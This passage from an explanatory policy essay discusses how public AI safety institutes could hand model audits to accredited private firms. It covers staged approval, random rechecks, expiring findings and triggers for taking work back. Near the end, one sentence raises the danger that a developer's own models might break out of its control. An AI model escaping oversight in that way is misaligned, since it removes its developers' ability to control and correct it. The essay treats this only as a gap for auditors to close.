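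The institutes' guidance shows which testing practices have begun to settle. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of ten members including Britain, the United States and the EU, advises third-party evaluators on running existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out adversarial testing, expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers evaluators elsewhere for most questions about AI agents, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names as a priority for the network's next guidance.

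A regulator can approve auditors in the same piecemeal way. Kalkar and colleagues want each approval to cover a defined category of work, so a firm approved to assess AI tutors would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking skills. At first the regulator would check what it can already verify, such as expertise and record-keeping. It would also require auditors to use validated methods as those became available.

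### Gathering evidence before judging it

The public body can also hand over some steps of an audit before others. The institutes' guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is a sign that evaluators agree more about how to run a test than about what its results mean. Private firms could therefore run the tests while the public body keeps deciding whether the results are acceptable.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates producing facts from analysing evidence. For example, a security tester who breaks into a company's network produces a fact, which an analyst then weighs with many others to estimate the overall danger. Buck thinks the two jobs may need very different skills and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want private auditors' findings to serve as evidence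 for regulators and courts, not as verdicts.

Facts are also easier to recheck. If a firm reports that a model solved 30 of 100 hacking exercises and supplies the records, a second team can repeat the exercises. If the firm reports only that the model is acceptably safe, based on confidential information, readers have to trust the firm's judgement as well as its honesty.

Nine public bodies tried a version of this division in a joint test of AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran most of the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants from other countries then analysed the results in their own languages, using a common marking guide. The aim was to improve methods, so the report doesn't name the models.

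Under this split, whoever gathers the evidence can shape the verdict by choosing easy tasks or stopping early when a model is hard to test. The public body should therefore approve the plan before testing starts and receive the full records afterwards. Reading those records takes a lot of work. UK AISI reports that AI judges could give a rough indication of how agents had behaved but could not reliably replace human evaluators. A public body that keeps only the judging still needs many skilled people.

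### Joint audits and rechecks

Before a private team works alone, it could audit a few models alongside the public team. Both teams would have the same access and record their verdicts separately. The public team might lead the first audits and the private team the later ones, until the regulator has seen how the private team handles a model that nobody has examined before.

Once private auditors work alone, the public body can recheck some of their work. Kalkar and colleagues propose rechecking a random selection of audits, along with those that have the highest stakes or have drawn credible complaints. The reviewers would accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or find it seriously deficient. An auditor whose conclusion lacked support would pay for further testing, and one with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments while the regulator reviewed its approval.

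Random selection alone would be a slow way to find bad audits. Suppose private firms carry out 12 audits a year, the government repeats three chosen at random, and one of the 12 is badly wrong. The government has a one-in-four chance of picking that audit. If this happened every year, the chance of picking at least one bad audit within three years would be about 58%, and the government's team would still have to spot the mistake. It makes sense to choose some audits at random, to keep every auditor careful, and to use the remaining checks on the models that could do the most harm.

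Repeat tests need funding that nobody can withhold when the results are embarrassing. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for these tests, which companies would fund but could not block from being used. They also say that the body that approves auditors should not carry out evaluations, because doing both would create a conflict of interest.

That separation is sensible, but the government still needs people who can test models. Without them, it couldn't take work back as the Federal Aviation Administration did from Boeing. One public office could approve the auditors, and another, such as a testing institute, could repeat some of their audits and keep its skills up to date.

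### Expiry dates and taking work back

An audit result should lapse when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when a key one no longer holds. For instance, a finding that a model can't break into networks might assume the model has no internet access. That finding would expire the day the developer connected the model to the internet.

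Permission to audit should also expire. If private auditors had permission to test models' hacking skills for two years at a time, the regulator would have to review their results before renewing it. Without an expiry date, the arrangement would continue unless an official was willing to confront the industry. Permissions for different categories of work should expire on different dates, so that the public body never has to take back all the work at once.

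The public body also needs the powers to demand the model and the auditor's records, replace the auditor, order a new test and run one itself, even if it rarely uses them. Legislators would have to grant these powers before the handover, because a company has little reason to agree to them during a dispute.

A published list of triggers would help officials act before a disaster. It might look like this.

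| What happens | What the public body does |
|---|---|
| One firm misses planted faults that others find | Stops giving that firm new work of this kind |
| Most firms miss the same planted fault | Takes over that type of test until the method improves |
| A recheck reverses a firm's verdict | Has another team review the firm's recent audits |
| A model does something that its auditor had judged very unlikely | Investigates, and retests similar models |
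| Models gain an ability that the standard doesn't cover | Tests that ability itself |

The regulator has to set these triggers to allow for the mistakes that good auditors make. An auditor who misses only 5% of faults will miss at least one of 20 planted faults 64% of the time. If the regulator stopped auditors who missed three or more of the 20, it would wrongly stop about 8% of these good auditors and catch about 79% of those who miss 20% of faults. A stricter trigger makes sense for tests where a single miss could be catastrophic, even though it would stop a larger share of competent auditors.

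### If AI changes too fast

Auditing work may change too quickly for anyone to measure whether private auditors are ready to take it over. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and the tests of readiness have the same problem. A regulator might need a year to assemble 60 planted faults and test several firms on them. By then, developers would have released several new generations of models, and an auditor's skill at finding faults in the old ones might not carry over. On this argument, private auditors could keep passing tests that were always out of date, so the public body should never hand over completely.

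Supporters of a handover can reply that some parts of an audit change more slowly than others. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own release procedure can use much the same method next year. According to UK AISI, the government institutes already agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, and these aims don't depend on any particular model. Brundage and colleagues themselves would review slow-moving matters, such as governance, at regular intervals and after new releases or serious incidents, and would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously.

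The reply is convincing for those parts, and it suggests a handover with no final date. The public body would work on the newest dangers, write down methods as they became reliable, and pass them on one at a time. It would also take work back when an established method missed a new danger. For example, the seemingly settled methods of security audits are mostly designed to catch attackers from outside the company. An auditor who checked only for intruders would have missed the danger that OpenAI's own models might break out.

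How much such a handover achieves depends on how much of the expected harm the transferred audits cover. Private auditors might take over 90% of audit hours while the remaining 10% covered most of that harm. The public body would then save a lot of money, but it would still need its best testers for the work that is hardest to evaluate.
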